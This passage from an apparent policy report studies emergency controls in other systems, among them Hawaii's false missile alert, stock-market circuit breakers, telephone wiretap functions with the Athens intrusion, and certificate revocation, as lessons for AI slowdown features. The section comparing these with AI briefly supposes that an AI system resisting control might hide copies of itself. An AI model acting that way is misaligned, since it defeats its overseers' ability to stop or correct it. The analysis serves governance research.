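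At 8:05 the night supervisor telephoned the day shift, posing as the US military's Pacific Command, and played a recording. It began and ended with "exercise, exercise, exercise", but in between it used the script for a real attack, including the words "this is not a drill". Other officers in the room understood that it was an exercise. The officer at the alert terminal later said in writing that he had heard only the part about it not being a drill. (He refused to speak to the FCC's investigators, who could not judge whether this was true.)

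He chose the live missile alert from a menu that listed live and test messages together. The confirmation prompt had the same wording for live alerts and tests, and he clicked "yes". Nobody else had to approve it. At 8:07, phones and broadcasters across Hawaii carried a warning that a ballistic missile was incoming and that people should take shelter.

The agency learned of the mistake almost immediately, when the officer's own phone sounded at 8:08. The director told the governor at 8:09. At 8:12 the agency sent a cancellation, but this only instructed equipment to stop repeating the alert. It did not remove the warning from phones that had already received it or tell anyone that the danger was over.

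Staff spent the next quarter of an hour calling counties and broadcasters while members of the public jammed the agency's phone lines. The first public correction appeared on Facebook and Twitter at 8:20. The governor shared it four minutes later, and said he would have done so sooner if he had known his Twitter password. Staff did not meet to discuss sending a correction through the alert system itself until 8:27. They decided it best fitted the "Civil Emergency Message" category, then called FEMA at 8:30 and got through on the second attempt. After 45 seconds everyone on the call agreed with the choice. An official then had to write the correction from scratch, and it went out at 8:45, 38 minutes after the alert.

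WFIT (2018) reported that the agency had run the missile drill six times eight days earlier. The drill ended when staff sent a test message to FEMA, so they had rehearsed launching an alert many times but had no procedure for withdrawing one. Reversal was the missing step in the six-step chain, as it had been in 1971.

A usable cancellation needs most of what the original alert needs: agreed wording, someone with authority to send it, valid credentials and a channel that reaches the same people. Preparing these in advance takes little effort. After its false missile alert, Hawaii wrote a correction template, required two officers to approve every alert and test, asked its software supplier to separate the live and test screens, and suspended its missile drills. The agency dismissed the officer who sent the alert, and its director resigned.

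### Public response and trust

Bhavini Murthy and colleagues at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention analysed more than 14,000 tweets posted during the 38-minute false alert and the 38 minutes after it. During the alert, people mostly passed on the warning, tried to check whether it was real and expressed fear. After the correction, they complained that they had not known how to protect themselves and said they no longer trusted the authorities or the alert system. The psychologists Nickolas Jones and Roxane Cohen Silver, who also used Twitter data, found that expressed anxiety kept rising until the correction, and that users who had been calmest before the alert took longest to settle down.

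Twitter users are not a representative sample of Hawaii's residents, and an angry tweet on the day is weak evidence of how someone would react to another warning years later. The two studies do suggest that the delay itself was harmful, since people spent it searching for confirmation that the agency already had.

National surveys suggest that trust also depends on who appears to be sending the alert. In one study cited by the Congressional Research Service, people considered a "national alert" more trustworthy than a "presidential alert", the name the FCC dropped in 2021. About 29 percent wanted to be able to opt out of alerts from the president. Three New Yorkers sued to stop FEMA's first presidential test message to phones in 2018, but a federal judge refused to block it. Researchers found little partisan division after the test. Rumours are a continuing problem. Before the November 2026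 test, FEMA felt it had to post "No blackouts, no secret emergencies", according to EconoTimes' *FEMA Says U.S. Alert Test Was Scheduled as Routine Exercise* (2026).

### Weak equipment and the FCC's review

An intruder can also cause a false activation. Carr (2026), in *Statement of Chairman Brendan Carr*, recalled a hoax more than a decade earlier in which television viewers in several states received an emergency alert about the dead rising from their graves. Alerting equipment shares general weaknesses with other office equipment, such as unchanged factory passwords, missing software updates and exposure to the internet. Receivers using the older broadcast format also have no reliable way to check who sent correctly formatted tones, so the daisy chain can spread a forgery just as it would a real alert.

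Aging systems make this worse. In the 2023 test, 23 percent of participants used outdated software or equipment, which had the lowest success rates and could no longer receive updates.

In August 2025 the FCC began what it called a ground-up review of the alert systems. The first results came in June 2026 in *Modernization of the Nation's Alerting Systems* (2026). Stations must now take basic precautions, which SC Media's *FCC approves new cybersecurity rules for emergency alerts and undersea cables* (2026) lists as strong passwords, prompt security updates and firewalls. The FCC also dropped a broader 2022 proposal to make stations report break-ins and certify each year that they had a cybersecurity plan. This spares small stations some paperwork but leaves the FCC with less information about attacks.

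The more ambitious changes are still proposals. One would require stations to authenticate every alert before transmitting it. Digital signatures, the obvious method, would make forgery much harder, but a station with an expired or missing key might reject a genuine warning.

Another proposal would let stations replace their dedicated alert boxes with software. The National Association of Broadcasters asked for the change in March 2025, arguing that engineers could update software remotely without taking the alert equipment out of service. *State Broadcasters Want the FCC to Ease Into Software-Based EAS* (Langan, 2026) reports that state broadcasters' associations want working hardware to stay in place. A gradual change seems sensible, because remote updates would help with the outdated equipment but a single faulty update could disable alerts at many stations at once.

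## Automatic trading halts on stock markets

When US share prices fall far enough in a single day, every stock exchange in the country stops trading for 15 minutes, without an order from any official. Between 1988, when the first version of the rule took effect, and an official review in 2021, the rule stopped the market six times on five days. These halts provide a much better record to study than national alerts, since no president has ever sent a real one. The rule is also the closest working example of a slowdown feature inside commercial infrastructure.

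### How a market-wide halt works

Trading in all shares and share options stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500, an index of the share prices of 500 large American companies, falls 7 percent below the previous day's close. A fall of 13 percent stops trading for another 15 minutes, and a fall of 20 percent closes the market for the day. The 7 and 13 percent halts can each happen only once a day, and neither applies from 3:25 p.m. onwards, since the market closes at 4:00.

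The *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021) describes how the halts work. The exchanges and FINRA, the brokerage industry's self-regulator, wrote it for a review requested by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the US stock market. Each morning a central data processor calculates the index values that would amount to falls of 7, 13 and 20 percent. From 9:30 a.m. it compares the index, which updates every second, with these values. If the index crosses one of them, the processor alerts the exchanges, and each exchange sends out a halt message for every share it lists. Fifteen minutes later each company's home exchange holds an auction to find a new price, and the other exchanges wait for that auction before they trade the share again.

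People completed the decision and authorisation steps of the six-step activation chain when they wrote the trading-halt rule, and they planned the reversal then too. The New York Stock Exchange's halt notice of 18 March 2020 gave the reopening time to the second, whereas Hawaii's officials had to write their correction to the false missile alert while the public was still sheltering.

### The 1987 crash and the first rules

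On 19 October 1987 the Dow Jones Industrial Average (the "Dow", an index of 30 large companies) fell by almost 23 percent. The markets nearly shut down the next day, according to the SEC's *Trading Analysis of October 27 and 28, 1997* (1998), a staff report. Heavy selling forced exchanges to stop trading in many individual shares, and several options and futures exchanges suspended trading without coordinating. Rumours spread that some clearing houses, which settle trades, had failed. A presidential task force under Nicholas Brady concluded that planned halts would be better than "the unavoidable circuit breakers of chaos and system failure".

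The exchanges adopted their first rules for halting trading in October 1988. A 250-point fall in the Dow would stop trading for an hour, and a 400-point fall would stop it for two. Regulators wanted all the markets to stop together, on terms known in advance, so that buyers and sellers had time to absorb the news. They did not intend the halts to hold prices up.

### How 250 points shrank

The Dow stood at roughly 2,100 in 1988, so the 250-point trigger was a fall of about 12 percent. Share prices then rose for years while the triggers stayed at the same number of points, so smaller percentage falls were enough to halt trading.

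| Date | Triggers | Fall in the Dow needed |
|---|---|---|
| October 1988 | 250 and 400 points | 12% and 19% |
| July 1996 | 250 and 400 points | 4.5% and 7% |
| January 1997 | 350 and 550 points | 5.4% and 8.5% |
| 27 October 1997 | 350 and 550 points | 4.5% and 7.1% |
| April 1998 | Percentages | 10%, 20% and 30% |

Regulators had foreseen the problem. In 1988, a federal working group expected quarterly reviews to keep the triggers near 12 and 20 percent. By late 1996, a 4.1 percent fall would halt trading, and the SEC was pressing the exchanges to limit halts to declines of "historic proportions", as the Los Angeles Times' *SEC Urges Markets to Ease Circuit Breakers* reported. The exchanges raised the triggers in January 1997, but rising prices had undone much of the increase by October.

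The automatic halts were first triggered on 27 October 1997, amid financial turmoil in Asia. The Dow, which had last closed at about 7,715, was down 350 points by 2:36 p.m., and trading stopped for half an hour. When trading resumed, the Dow fell another 200 points in 24 minutes. This triggered a second halt, which closed the market half an hour early with the Dow down 7.2 percent. The next day it rose 4.7 percent. If the triggers had been set at the same percentages of the Dow as in 1988, they would have been about 925 and 1,465 points, and neither halt would have happened.

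SEC staff interviewed the most active trading firms, all of which thought the 350-point trigger was too low. The Dow had fallen that far, in percentage terms, on 11 other days since 1945. Most firms found the halt harmless but of little use, and their traders waited for it to end. The early close did more damage. One firm lost over $1 million because it could not close out an options position, and staff warned that losses could have been far larger if many options had been expiring that day.

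The control decayed because the surrounding system changed. All the equipment worked, but the market had nearly quadrupled since 1988 and the triggers had barely changed. This made the control too easy to set off, the opposite of what happened to the ventilators.

Percentage triggers fixed the drift, but it was still unclear which percentages to choose. In the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, the Dow fell about 9 percent between 2:32 and 2:45 p.m. and rebounded within minutes. Some shares traded for one cent. The fall stopped short of the 10 percent trigger, which in any case no longer applied after 2:30 p.m. A separate automatic brake paused the main S&P 500 futures contract for five seconds at about 2:45, just as the fall ended. The timing suggests that the pause ended the crash, but one episode can't establish that. In 2012 the exchanges adopted the present 7, 13 and 20 percent triggers, switched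 to the broader S&P 500 and extended the cut-off to 3:25 p.m.

### August 2015

The Flash Crash also led to trading halts for individual shares. *The Determinants of ETF Trading Pauses on August 24th, 2015* (Gerig and Murphy, 2016) describes the version in force that day, called limit up-limit down. Software tracks each share's average price over the previous five minutes and sets a band around it, which for large companies was 5 percent either side for most of the day. Nobody may trade outside the band. If the best available price stays at the edge for more than 15 seconds, trading in that share pauses for at least five minutes. More than 90 percent of the time, a price that reaches the edge moves away within five seconds, too soon to trigger a pause, according to the SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Approving the Eighteenth Amendment* (2019).

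When share prices plunged at the opening on 24 August 2015, automatic halts stopped trading 1,278 times. Of these halts, 1,058 were in 327 exchange-traded products (mostly funds whose shares trade like a company's), an average of about three each. InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide* reports that 80 percent of such products had no halts. SEC economists Gerig and Murphy found that halts were most common in funds where trading volume had jumped or where buyers and sellers had withdrawn their offers. The funds that most closely followed the S&P 500 were 21 times more likely to be halted than those that followed it least.

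Halting trading was easier than restarting it. The fund industry's trade body, ICI, concluded that the halts had worked but that exchanges had no common rules for reopening. If a share's home exchange had not found a price after ten minutes, other trading venues could resume without one, and an unreliable price could quickly lead to another pause. The SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Approving the Twelfth Amendment* (2017) ended that practice. A pause now lasts until the home exchange reopens trading in the share, unless a technical failure prevents it.

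The market-wide halt did not trigger, though it probably should have. The largest S&P 500 fund fell 7.8 percent and the main futures contract fell 7 percent, but the official index fell only 5.2 percent. Hedge Fund Alpha's *Equity Market Volatility*, which reprints the SEC's summary of the episode, gives the likely reason. The index used prices from each company's home exchange, and by 9:35 the New York Stock Exchange had opened trading in only 38 percent of its S&P 500 companies. For the rest, the index still used Friday's closing prices. If a third of an index by value is calculated from old prices, an 8 percent fall in the market lowers the index by only about 5.3 percent. The company that calculates the index later switched to prices from all exchanges.

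### China, January 2016

China's market-wide halt rule took effect on Monday 4 January 2016 and lasted four days. A 5 percent move in the CSI 300, an index of large Chinese companies, stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a 7 percent move closed the market for the day.

The circuit breaker tripped on its first day. Trading stopped at 1:12 p.m., according to HKEX's *Notification on Circuit Breaker Announcement* (2016), and was due to restart at 1:27. By 1:33 the index was down 7 percent and the market closed. On Thursday trading stopped at about 9:42 a.m. and the market closed for the day at around 10:00, half an hour after opening, according to Shine's *Circuit breaker suspended. Now what?* Because of the pause, investors could trade for only about 15 minutes that day.

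The China Securities Regulatory Commission suspended the rule that night. It said the rule was not the main reason for the slump but had done more harm than good, because it prompted investors to sell as the index approached the triggers (Shine, *Regulator dumps circuit breaker*).

The triggers were low for such a volatile market. BOFIT (2016), a Bank of Finland research institute, noted that they would have stopped trading 20 times during the previous summer alone. They were also only two percentage points apart, compared with six in the United States. New York's triggers had been similarly close in October 1997, at 2.6 points apart, and there too the market fell from one to the next soon after reopening.

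Investors had another reason to sell that week, because a six-month ban on sales by major shareholders was about to expire. The regulator then kept part of the ban. The main Shanghai index rose nearly 2 percent on Friday, but this recovery is hard to interpret because investors were reacting to both that decision and the suspension of the trading halts.

### March 2020

The current US rule went unused until the first weeks of the COVID-19 pandemic, when it stopped the market four times in eight trading days.

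| Date in 2020 | Time of the 7% halt | Lowest point of the day | Close |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9:34 a.m. | −8.0% | −7.6% |
| 12 March | 9:35 a.m. | −9.6% | −9.5% |
| 16 March | 9:30 a.m. | −12.2% | −12% |
| 18 March | 12:56 p.m. | −9.8% | −5.2% |

Each halt stopped trading in more than 9,000 shares and other securities, and every S&P 500 company was trading again within 15 minutes of the halt's end. The MWCB Working Group concluded that the rule had worked as intended and appeared to have calmed the market without causing harm.

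The group did find some weaknesses. Chicago's futures exchange did not receive the automatic halt messages. Its staff learned of each halt on a conference call and stopped trading by hand about a minute later, after about 4,400 contracts had traded. Options exchanges had to cancel about 5,000 trades that arrived too late. The index had no fully independent backup, although its provider ran three data centres and said it intended to set up such a backup. An error in the index could therefore stop the whole market or, as in 2015, fail to stop it.

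The claim that the halts calmed the markets is harder to assess. The group's members were the exchanges and FINRA, with advisers from large trading and investment firms, so they were largely evaluating their own system. Three of the four halts also came within six minutes of the opening, which is often the most volatile part of the day, and prices would probably have steadied somewhat anyway. *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* found that prices became more volatile immediately after reopening and that the gap between buying and selling prices widened. However, it also found that trading volume increased, especially purchases of the worst-hit shares, and on balance its overall assessment was favourable. A halt can interrupt a panic but can't reduce the damage a pandemic does to company profits. Hui Chen, a finance professor at MIT, asked whether such frequent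 pauses were necessary during a major economic shock, as MIT Sloan reported.

### The magnet effect

The magnet effect is the claim that expecting a halt makes it more likely. A trader who expects trading to halt soon may sell now to avoid being stuck with falling shares. If enough traders do the same, prices reach the trigger sooner, or reach it when they otherwise would not have.

*The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) uses a mathematical model to compare markets with and without a halt. In the model, prices become much more volatile as they approach the level that triggers a halt, which makes a halt more likely (a "magnet effect"), and trading activity spikes. The paper's market data supported these predictions. The paper concludes that halts can leave investors better or worse off overall. *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers*, another theoretical paper,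 also derives a magnet effect and, as a remedy, proposes triggering halts when volatility reaches a set level instead of when prices do.

The effect is hard to observe in practice because prices move fast on bad days regardless of the rules. In October 1997 the shares in the S&P 500 fell ten times faster in the 24 minutes before the early close than they had that morning, and nearly every firm that SEC staff interviewed blamed the approaching 550-point trigger. But the fall did not accelerate steadily, and it slowed slightly just before the close. Evidence for a pull towards the 350-point trigger was weaker still, since the Dow had come within seven points of it earlier that afternoon and then recovered by about 70.

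The Chinese evidence is also mixed. *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* found that the two days of halts delayed the market's adjustment to new prices and increased volatility. But *The cooling-off effect of price limits in the Chinese stock markets* (2018) found that daily limits on individual share prices had a calming effect. Those limits cap prices without closing the market, so they are an imperfect comparison.

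After March 2020 the MWCB Working Group concluded that the evidence did not support a magnet effect, a rush to sell before a halt, at 7 or 13 percent. One of its arguments, that prices kept falling after the 7 percent halts, is weak because a magnet effect occurs before a halt and the 7 percent trigger can't trip twice in a day. Its better evidence is that the index fell 12.2 percent on 16 March and turned around before reaching 13. On 11 March it had fallen just over 6 percent without reaching 7. These two days don't settle the matter, but they are evidence against a strong magnet effect.

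The length of the halt may explain much of the disagreement. The clearest signs of a rush, in New York in 1997 and in China in 2016, came before triggers that would close the market for the day. A trader who faces a 15-minute wait has much less reason to hurry. If that is right, the US rule could still cause a rush as the market nears a 20 percent fall, the only trigger that now ends the day's trading. The market has never fallen that far under the present rule, and the working group drew no conclusion about that trigger.

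### Why the US rule lasted

The US rule gives officials no discretion, so nobody can accuse them of stopping the market to protect a favoured bank or to help the president before an election. It also leaves little room for mission creep, since only a fall in the index can trigger a halt. Trading stops in all shares at once. A 15-minute halt takes up less than 4 percent of the trading day, and everyone knows when it will end.

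These features can't be the whole explanation, because China's rule was just as automatic and also applied to the whole market. The obvious differences are that the Chinese rule closed the market for the day more easily and that the two countries responded differently when their rules went wrong. The Chinese regulator withdrew its rule within a week. In the United States, two senators asked for a full study two days after the October 1997 halt, and the President's Working Group on Financial Markets (1998) delivered it the following August. By then the exchanges had raised the triggers.

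The single-share halts developed even more gradually. They ran as a pilot from April 2013, with six extensions and fourteen amendments, before the SEC made them permanent in 2019. All three comment letters on the proposal supported it, though one commenter wanted experts from outside the exchanges on the committee that runs the system. That request was reasonable, given how much of the reviewing the exchanges do themselves. The exchanges must now publish statistics every quarter and an assessment every year.

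Regular tests revealed faults that no actual halt had yet exposed. The central data processors run market-wide tests four times a year, and each exchange must take part in at least two. In 2019, while preparing their first rehearsal of the morning after a 20 percent fall, the exchanges discovered that they planned to reopen in different ways and that one processor would have rejected the official closing prices on the day of the crash. They fixed both problems in March 2020, the same month as the four halts.

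### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

AI has no measure of danger equivalent to a share index, which is a single public number that updates every second. A rule could use a substitute, such as the cost and revenue thresholds in proposed AI bills, but any fixed figure may become outdated, as the 250-point trigger did. Switching to a percentage solved this problem for shares because each day's index can be compared with the previous close, but it's not clear what the equivalent baseline would be for an AI system.

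Share trading also passes through a small number of exchanges under one regulator. Even so, stopping trading in Chicago took a phone call and an extra minute. AI models run in many data centres across several countries, and anyone who has downloaded a model's weights (the numbers that make it work) can run it without asking the developer. Gruetzemacher warned that an AI system that resists control might hide copies of itself, whereas panicked sellers don't hide from the exchange.

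A market halt can help partly because waiting gives buyers time to notice that shares have become cheap. The reopening auction then tests whether they are willing to buy. A pause in AI development would need someone to do specific work in the meantime, such as checking a model for dangerous abilities, and an agreed test for when to resume. It would also have to last weeks or months. If traders rush to trade before a halt because of how long it will last, AI companies that saw such a pause coming would have a strong reason to finish their largest training runs first.

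## Wiretap functions built into telephone networks

Phone companies' equipment has a function, called "lawful interception", that copies a customer's calls to the police once a court has approved. It stays dormant on almost every line, but police use it in ordinary criminal investigations, so decay is less of a worry than activation by an intruder. Unlike a trading halt, which everyone in the market can see, a wiretap is only useful if the person on the line doesn't notice it, and this secrecy also makes misuse hard to notice.

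### How a lawful wiretap works

Prevelakis and Spinellis describe the usual wiretap procedure in *The Athens Affair*. An officer gets a warrant from a court and takes it to the phone company. Staff there enter the suspect's number into a management program, which instructs the switch, the computer that connects calls, to copy any call the suspect makes or receives onto a second line that runs to the police.

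This produces two lists, one of requests in the management program and one of active taps in the switch. An active tap with no matching request probably means someone has broken in, so a company can catch many intruders just by comparing the lists.

### What the 1994 law required

In the United States, the *Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act* (1994), or CALEA, requires phone companies to have wiretap functions in their networks. Congress wanted police to still be able to wiretap calls as networks became digital and wireless, according to the Congressional Research Service.

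When the police have a court order or other lawful authorisation, a carrier must be able to isolate one customer's communications and let the police listen to them. It must also be able to supply details such as the numbers dialled, and to deliver all of this to a place the police choose. It must do this unobtrusively and protect the privacy of everyone else on the network.

The law doesn't let police agencies dictate how a company designs its equipment. A carrier must decrypt a customer's messages only if it supplied the encryption and holds the key. The law also exempts "information services", which include stored files and electronic messaging.

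Under Section 105, a tap inside a carrier's switching premises may start only with lawful authorisation and "the affirmative intervention of an individual officer or employee of the carrier", so the police can't switch it on by themselves. In Hawaii, by contrast, one officer could send a missile alert to the whole state without anyone else's approval.

Carriers had four years to comply, until October 1998, but the equipment wasn't ready. *The Implementation of the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act*, by the Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General, records that the FCC extended the deadline to June 2000 for all carriers. The FBI was also disputing the industry's technical standard, which it said lacked functions that the law required.

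Congress authorised $500 million to help pay for the work. Equipment installed by the start of 1995 counted as compliant until the carrier replaced or substantially upgraded it, unless the government paid for the changes sooner. As with gasoline rationing, the government had the legal power years before it had the capability.

### Broadband and internet calls

In 2005 the FCC extended CALEA to broadband providers and to internet telephone services that connect to the ordinary phone network. The law lets the FCC add any service that has largely replaced local telephone service, if the public would benefit. The FCC's *Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act and Broadband Access and Services* (2006) set out the details, and the companies had until 14 May 2007 to comply, according to the FCC's *Section 107(c) and Section 109(b) Petitions*.

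Universities, civil liberties groups and technology companies challenged the extension in court. They argued that CALEA exempts information services, and that the FCC itself had classified broadband as one under the main communications statute. In June 2006 a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the FCC by two votes to one, in *American Council on Education v. FCC*. The majority thought it reasonable to apply CALEA to the transmission part of broadband, even if the rest was an information service. Judge Harry Edwards dissented because he thought Congress had plainly left the internet out.

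The best argument for calling the extension an update is that the law's purpose didn't change. Police still needed lawful authorisation, and without the extension a suspect could have escaped a wiretap by switching to an internet phone. Congress had also already written the replacement clause, apparently because it expected technology to change.

The best argument for calling the wiretap law's extension to broadband mission creep is that a broadband line carries far more information about a person's life than a telephone line did in 1994. Congress had exempted information services, and the FCC extended the law without asking Congress to vote again. By contrast, Congress did approve the wider role of the national medical stockpile. The extension also put interception functions into many more networks, and each of them then had to be secured.

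The extension was not mission creep if that term means use for a new purpose. The FCC also made the change openly, through public rulemaking, and defended it in court. But the critics had a point about consent, because a legislature that approves a dormant function in one kind of equipment has not necessarily approved it in whatever replaces that equipment.

### The Athens wiretaps

The clearest case of intruders using a dormant feature against its owners comes from Greece. In early 2003 Vodafone Greece, the country's largest mobile phone company, upgraded the software in its Ericsson switches. The upgrade included the wiretapping component, which let the switches copy calls. But Vodafone had not bought the optional program for managing taps, so its staff had no normal way to request a tap or check for one.

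Greece also did not yet have procedures for lawful interception in force. The presidential decree that specified them took effect on 10 March 2005, two years after the upgrade and six days after Ericsson told Vodafone that someone was misusing the function.

In August 2004, just before the Athens Olympics opened, intruders installed their own software in three Vodafone switches. The software activated the tapping function directly and sent copies of calls to 14 prepaid "shadow" phones. The roughly 100 targets included the prime minister and his wife, the ministers of defence, foreign affairs and justice, the mayor of Athens, journalists and peace activists. The Independent's *Vodafone fined £50m for wiretaps* puts the number of targets at 106.

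The intruders altered 29 of about 1,760 blocks of code in the switch software. Their program, equivalent to about 6,500 lines of code, kept its list of tapped numbers in a hidden part of memory and hid itself from technicians. Prevelakis and Spinellis believed it was the first such program anyone had found on a special-purpose system like a telephone switch. Writing it took rare expertise, but many people in Athens had the skills because a company there had developed software for these switches under contract for 15 years.

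A mistake by the intruders exposed the taps. On 24 January 2005 they updated their program on a fourth switch, which they had not been using to monitor calls, and the change stopped some text messages from getting through. The switch automatically reported the failures, and Vodafone asked Ericsson to investigate. Ericsson's staff searched the regular backups of each switch's programs and data, where they found the list of tapped numbers and then the program itself. By the time Ericsson warned Vodafone on 4 March, the taps had run for nearly seven months.

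### Lost records and fines

Vodafone's technicians isolated the program on 7 March, and the chief executive ordered its removal the next day. The shadow phones had made no calls since 4 March, but removing the program almost certainly warned whoever owned them. Investigators lost the chance to locate the phones while they were in use.

Routine procedures destroyed other evidence. The switches kept transaction logs for only five days because billing data needed the same storage, so the entries for 24 January were gone about a month before Ericsson identified the problem. In July 2005, during the investigation, Vodafone upgraded two of the three servers that staff used to access the switches' management system. This erased the access logs, and nobody had kept backups. That month the company also destroyed visitor books whose six-month retention period had ended. A state report found that the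 last person to access the switch before the text messages failed had used a visitor's badge, so investigators might have been able to identify one of the intruders from those books.

The police could have seized the equipment, but they mostly interviewed employees and accepted what Vodafone gave them, apparently because they feared disrupting the phone network.

In December 2006 the Greek communications privacy authority fined Vodafone €76 million. The authority found that the company had failed to protect its network, had not reported the surveillance software and had obstructed the investigation, according to The Independent and EDRi's *Wiretapping scandal in Greece ends with record fine*. Vodafone rejected the findings and said it would challenge them. In October 2007 the telecoms regulator fined the company another €19.1 million, according to Belic's *Vodafone Hellas fined over tapping*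 (2007).

Prevelakis and Spinellis worried that blaming Vodafone would encourage other companies to hide break-ins. That is a real danger when a company has reported an attack promptly and kept the evidence. The concern is weaker here because part of the complaint was that Vodafone had done neither.

Costas Tsalikidis, who ran network planning at Vodafone Greece, died in an apparent suicide the day after the chief executive ordered the program's removal. His family disputes that he killed himself, and nobody has established that he had any part in the tapping. In 2017 the European Court of Human Rights ordered Greece to pay his relatives €50,000 because the investigation into his death had been incomplete, according to Fox Business' *European court rules against Greece over wiretap death*.

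Nobody has proved who planted the software. The Intercept's *A Death in Athens* (2015) blamed the US National Security Agency (NSA). A former senior US intelligence official told the outlet that the NSA had installed surveillance equipment with the Greek government's approval to protect the Olympics, then secretly turned it back on after the Games. Greece issued an arrest warrant for a CIA official in February 2015. The agency's former deputy director would neither confirm nor deny its involvement. If the anonymous official was right, the equipment was first approved for temporary use, and nobody made sure it was removed when the Games ended.

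### Salt Typhoon

In September 2024 it emerged that Salt Typhoon, a hacking group that the US government says China sponsors, had broken into American phone and internet companies. The FCC later counted at least eight victims in the United States and said the campaign had affected dozens of countries.

In a joint statement that November, the FBI and CISA (the federal cybersecurity agency) confirmed that the hackers had stolen customers' call records and compromised the private communications of a limited number of people, mainly in government or politics. They also confirmed that the hackers had copied some of the information that American law enforcement agencies had sought under court orders.

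The last item doesn't mean that the hackers controlled the wiretap function or used it to start their own taps. The Wall Street Journal reported in October 2024 that they might have had access for months to the systems carriers use to answer lawful requests. Fortune (2024) described a further suspicion that they wanted information about surveillance of suspected foreign agents under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which could show China which of its spies the FBI was watching. But officials told reporters in December that they thought the hackers had wanted broad access to Americans' information. The officials also said they did not know how many victims there were or whether the hackers were still inside the networks.

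The known damage went well beyond wiretap data. A letter published by the Senate Commerce Committee (2025) cites US officials as saying that the intrusion allowed China to "geolocate millions of individuals". The hackers got in through publicly known flaws and other avoidable weaknesses, according to the FCC's *Protecting the Nation's Communications Systems From Cybersecurity Threats* (2025). The surveillance records gave them more to steal, but nothing the agencies confirmed suggests that the wiretap function let them in, so Salt Typhoon is weaker evidence than Athens against built-in wiretaps.

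### The fight over the FCC's response

In January 2025, five days before the change of administration, the FCC ruled that Section 105 of CALEA requires carriers to secure their networks against all unlawful interception. It said carriers were unlikely to meet that duty without basic precautions such as changing default passwords and requiring a second proof of identity at login, and that failing to fix known flaws would also appear to break the law. The FCC separately proposed requiring a wide range of communications companies to write and maintain cybersecurity plans.

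Carrier trade associations asked the FCC to withdraw the ruling, while the Electronic Privacy Information Center defended it. On 20 November 2025, the FCC, under new leadership, voted two to one to rescind it and dropped the proposed rules. The majority said that a law about wiretaps in one part of a network could not justify rules for the whole network, and that working with carriers had achieved more than fixed rules would. In USTelecom's *Joint Statement on FCC Rescinding Declaratory Ruling on CALEA* (2025), the associations welcomed the "agility" this gave them. *FCC Rescinds Contested Biden-Era Cybersecurity Ruling* (Cole, 2025) reported that an FCC Democrat said the decision gutted the agency's response to Salt Typhoon.

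The January ruling made technical sense, because an intruder who gets into an ordinary office system can move from there towards the switches, so protecting only the wiretap equipment isn't enough. Its legal basis was weaker. Section 105 refers to interception within a carrier's "switching premises", and the FCC had adopted the ruling without inviting public comment. The FCC had also read CALEA broadly in 2005, to require more interception, and that reading survived, but its 2025 reading, which required more security, did not.

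The carriers say they now fix flaws faster, restrict access more tightly and search for intruders more actively. But they promised these steps only "where practical and commensurate with the risk", a condition that outsiders can't easily check. Older rules still require carriers to file their wiretap security procedures with the FCC and to tell the police if they discover that someone has compromised a lawful wiretap. The FCC also pointed to a separate rule on reporting cyberattacks, which CISA expected at the time to adopt in May 2026.

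### Whether dormant access is itself a vulnerability

Security researchers concluded from the Athens case that interception functions built into networks become inviting targets for abuse. Spinellis attributes this view to the cryptographer Matt Blaze in *A Phone Exchange Rootkit*. Bellovin (2007) reached the same conclusion in *The Greek Cellphone Tapping Scandal* and put equal weight on keeping good records.

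They argue partly that a built-in wiretap function saves an intruder work. Without one, an intruder who wants to copy calls has to write software to do it, but in Athens the manufacturer had already written and tested the hardest part. A function designed so that the person on the line won't notice it also helps an intruder stay hidden. Legal safeguards don't help much against someone who never asks for permission. A rule about warrants could not have stopped the Athens intruders, because they bypassed the management program altogether.

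Law enforcement officials reply that courts need evidence, and that the choice is between well-designed and badly designed access. In 2014 James Comey, then director of the FBI, said he wanted a "front door" governed by clear law. He argued that building interception into a system from the start was safer than improvising it when the police arrived with a court order. On this view, the Athens case was an example of bad management, because Vodafone had only half of an interception system, kept its logs for less than a week and did not routinely compare taps against warrants.

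This argument has some merit, but a complete system might still have missed these intruders. Their software kept its taps out of the official register and hid itself when technicians listed the programs running on the switch. Prevelakis and Spinellis recommended checking records on a separate computer that a compromised switch could not alter. That would have made the tapping much easier to discover, but the wiretap function would still have been there to exploit.

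The researchers are right that built-in access gives hackers another target. Whether it is worth having depends on how well companies protect it and on how many serious crimes wiretaps help to solve, which the Athens and Salt Typhoon cases don't show. After Salt Typhoon, the US government partly sided with the researchers. In December 2024, CISA advised senior officials and other likely targets to use only end-to-end encrypted communications, which only the sender and recipient can read. Neither hackers nor courts can get the contents of those messages through a phone company's wiretap.

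The same objection applies to functions that stop a machine instead of listening to it, and the chipmaker Nvidia has raised it against kill switches in its AI chips. One advantage of a slowdown feature over a wiretap is that nobody would need to hide its use from the equipment's owner. The owner could be shown every activation and check it against a public order, which the target of a secret wiretap cannot do while the wiretap is running.

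## Revoking digital certificates on websites, browsers and cameras

A digital certificate is a signed statement that a particular public key belongs to a particular website, company or device. Browsers check certificates whenever they open a secure web page, and some cameras now use them to sign photographs. The system has a built-in emergency control: if someone steals the matching private key, the organisation that issued the certificate can revoke it, and software should then stop trusting it. Unlike a wiretap, which must stay secret, a revocation must be publicised, because it has no effect until the news reaches millions of separate devices.

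### How revocation works

Organisations called certificate authorities issue the certificates. A website's owner generates a public key and a private key, and shows the authority that they control the site's address, for example by putting a specified page on the site. The authority then signs a certificate that contains the address, the public key, a serial number and an expiry date.

A certificate authority uses its most valuable key, the root key, to sign an intermediate certificate, and uses the intermediate's key to sign certificates for individual sites. Browsers come with a list of trusted roots. When a browser opens a page, it follows the signatures from the site's certificate up to one of those roots and checks that no certificate in the chain has expired.

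None of these checks can detect a stolen key, so software has to find out separately whether the issuing authority has revoked the certificate. APNIC's *Revocation of X.509 certificates* (2026), an article from the internet registry for the Asia-Pacific region, describes two ways to do this. The browser can download the authority's revocation list, check the list's signature and date, and look for the certificate's serial number. It can also use the Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP) to send the serial number to the authority, which returns a signed answer of "good", "revoked" or "unknown".

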